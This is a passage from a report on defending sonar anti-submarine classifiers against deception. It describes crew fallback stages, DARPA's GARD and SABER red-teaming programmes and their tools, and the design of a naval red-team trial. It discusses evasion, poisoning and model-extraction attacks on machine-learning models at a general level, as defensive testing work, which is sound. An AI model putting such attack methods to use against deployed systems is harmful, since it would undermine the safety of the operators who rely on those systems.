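A crew therefore needs to decide in advance what will make them distrust the model. A failed hourly test is one reason, and repeated disagreement with the tone detector is another. They could then fall back in stages:

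1. Keep the classifier running, but use its scores only to decide which segments to examine first.
2. Load an older approved model, if the problem seems to come from an update.
3. Switch the classifier off and search with the tone detector, the spectrogram and headphones.

The last stage reduces coverage, because a crew can monitor fewer buoys without the model. The crew should keep recording the rest so that analysts ashore can examine the sound later. A navy could measure the effect by having crews search without the model in some exercises and comparing detection rates with and without it. Without such practice, an attacker could leave crews worse off than if they had never had a classifier, merely by making them distrust it.

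### Tests by people trying to break the system

A red team plays the attacker in a test. The US defence research agency DARPA has run two programmes relevant to such testing, though neither appears to have produced public results on sonar.

The earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences against deceptive inputs. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, researchers' attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model while overcoming stronger defences. GARD's most visible products are tools, including Armory, which DARPA (2021) describes as a testbed where researchers can run known attacks against a defence and change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks.

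GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He called its defences state of the art, but laboratory success does not establish how they would perform in a fielded military system. A navy could use the tools to test a sonar classifier if it first added attacks suited to underwater sound.

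DARPA announced its successor in spirit, SABER, in 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrated attacks on AI took place in laboratories where researchers had complete control of the data. DARPA's *SABER* page adds that much earlier work dealt with natural changes in a system's surroundings. SABER aims to build a red team that can attack AI in realistic field tests.

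Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier testing had focused too much on the model. He wants tests to also cover the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process. The plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of work on ground vehicles with four exercises. A similar stage with drones comes next, then a final period for recording the lessons.

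Some of SABER's rules would suit a sonar test well. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, such as the cameras and laser scanner on a ground vehicle. DARPA will also give the team different amounts of information about the system to find out how much each level of access helps, which white-box laboratory studies leave open.

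But *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) gives the scope as autonomous ground and aerial systems that could be deployed within one to three years, so submarine detection is not included.

SABER is still at an early stage, judging by its contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so its work could continue into 2028. Both announcements describe planned work, and no public source appears to give results from a SABER exercise or describe a naval red team attacking an ASW classifier. The SensorMAX trial at RIMPAC tested whether the system helped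 crews, with no reported attempt to deceive it.

#### What a naval test would take

A useful sea trial would need more runs than navies usually give to one piece of software. To show that an attack lowers detection from 90% to 70%, testers would need about 60 runs with the attack and 60 without it, at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false finding and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop). At six runs a day, the trial would take 20 days. A towed or self-propelled training target would be cheaper than a submarine, but it might not reproduce a submarine's faint sounds.

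The red team should also play ordinary noise at the same volume as its deceptive sound. If both lower detection equally, the attack is only masking the submarine, and the mathematical design of the deceptive sound has given the attacker no advantage. Some crews should not know which runs include an attack, because people who expect deception will check more carefully than they would on a normal patrol. The testers should record whether the classifier gave a wrong result, when the crew noticed a problem and what they did next.
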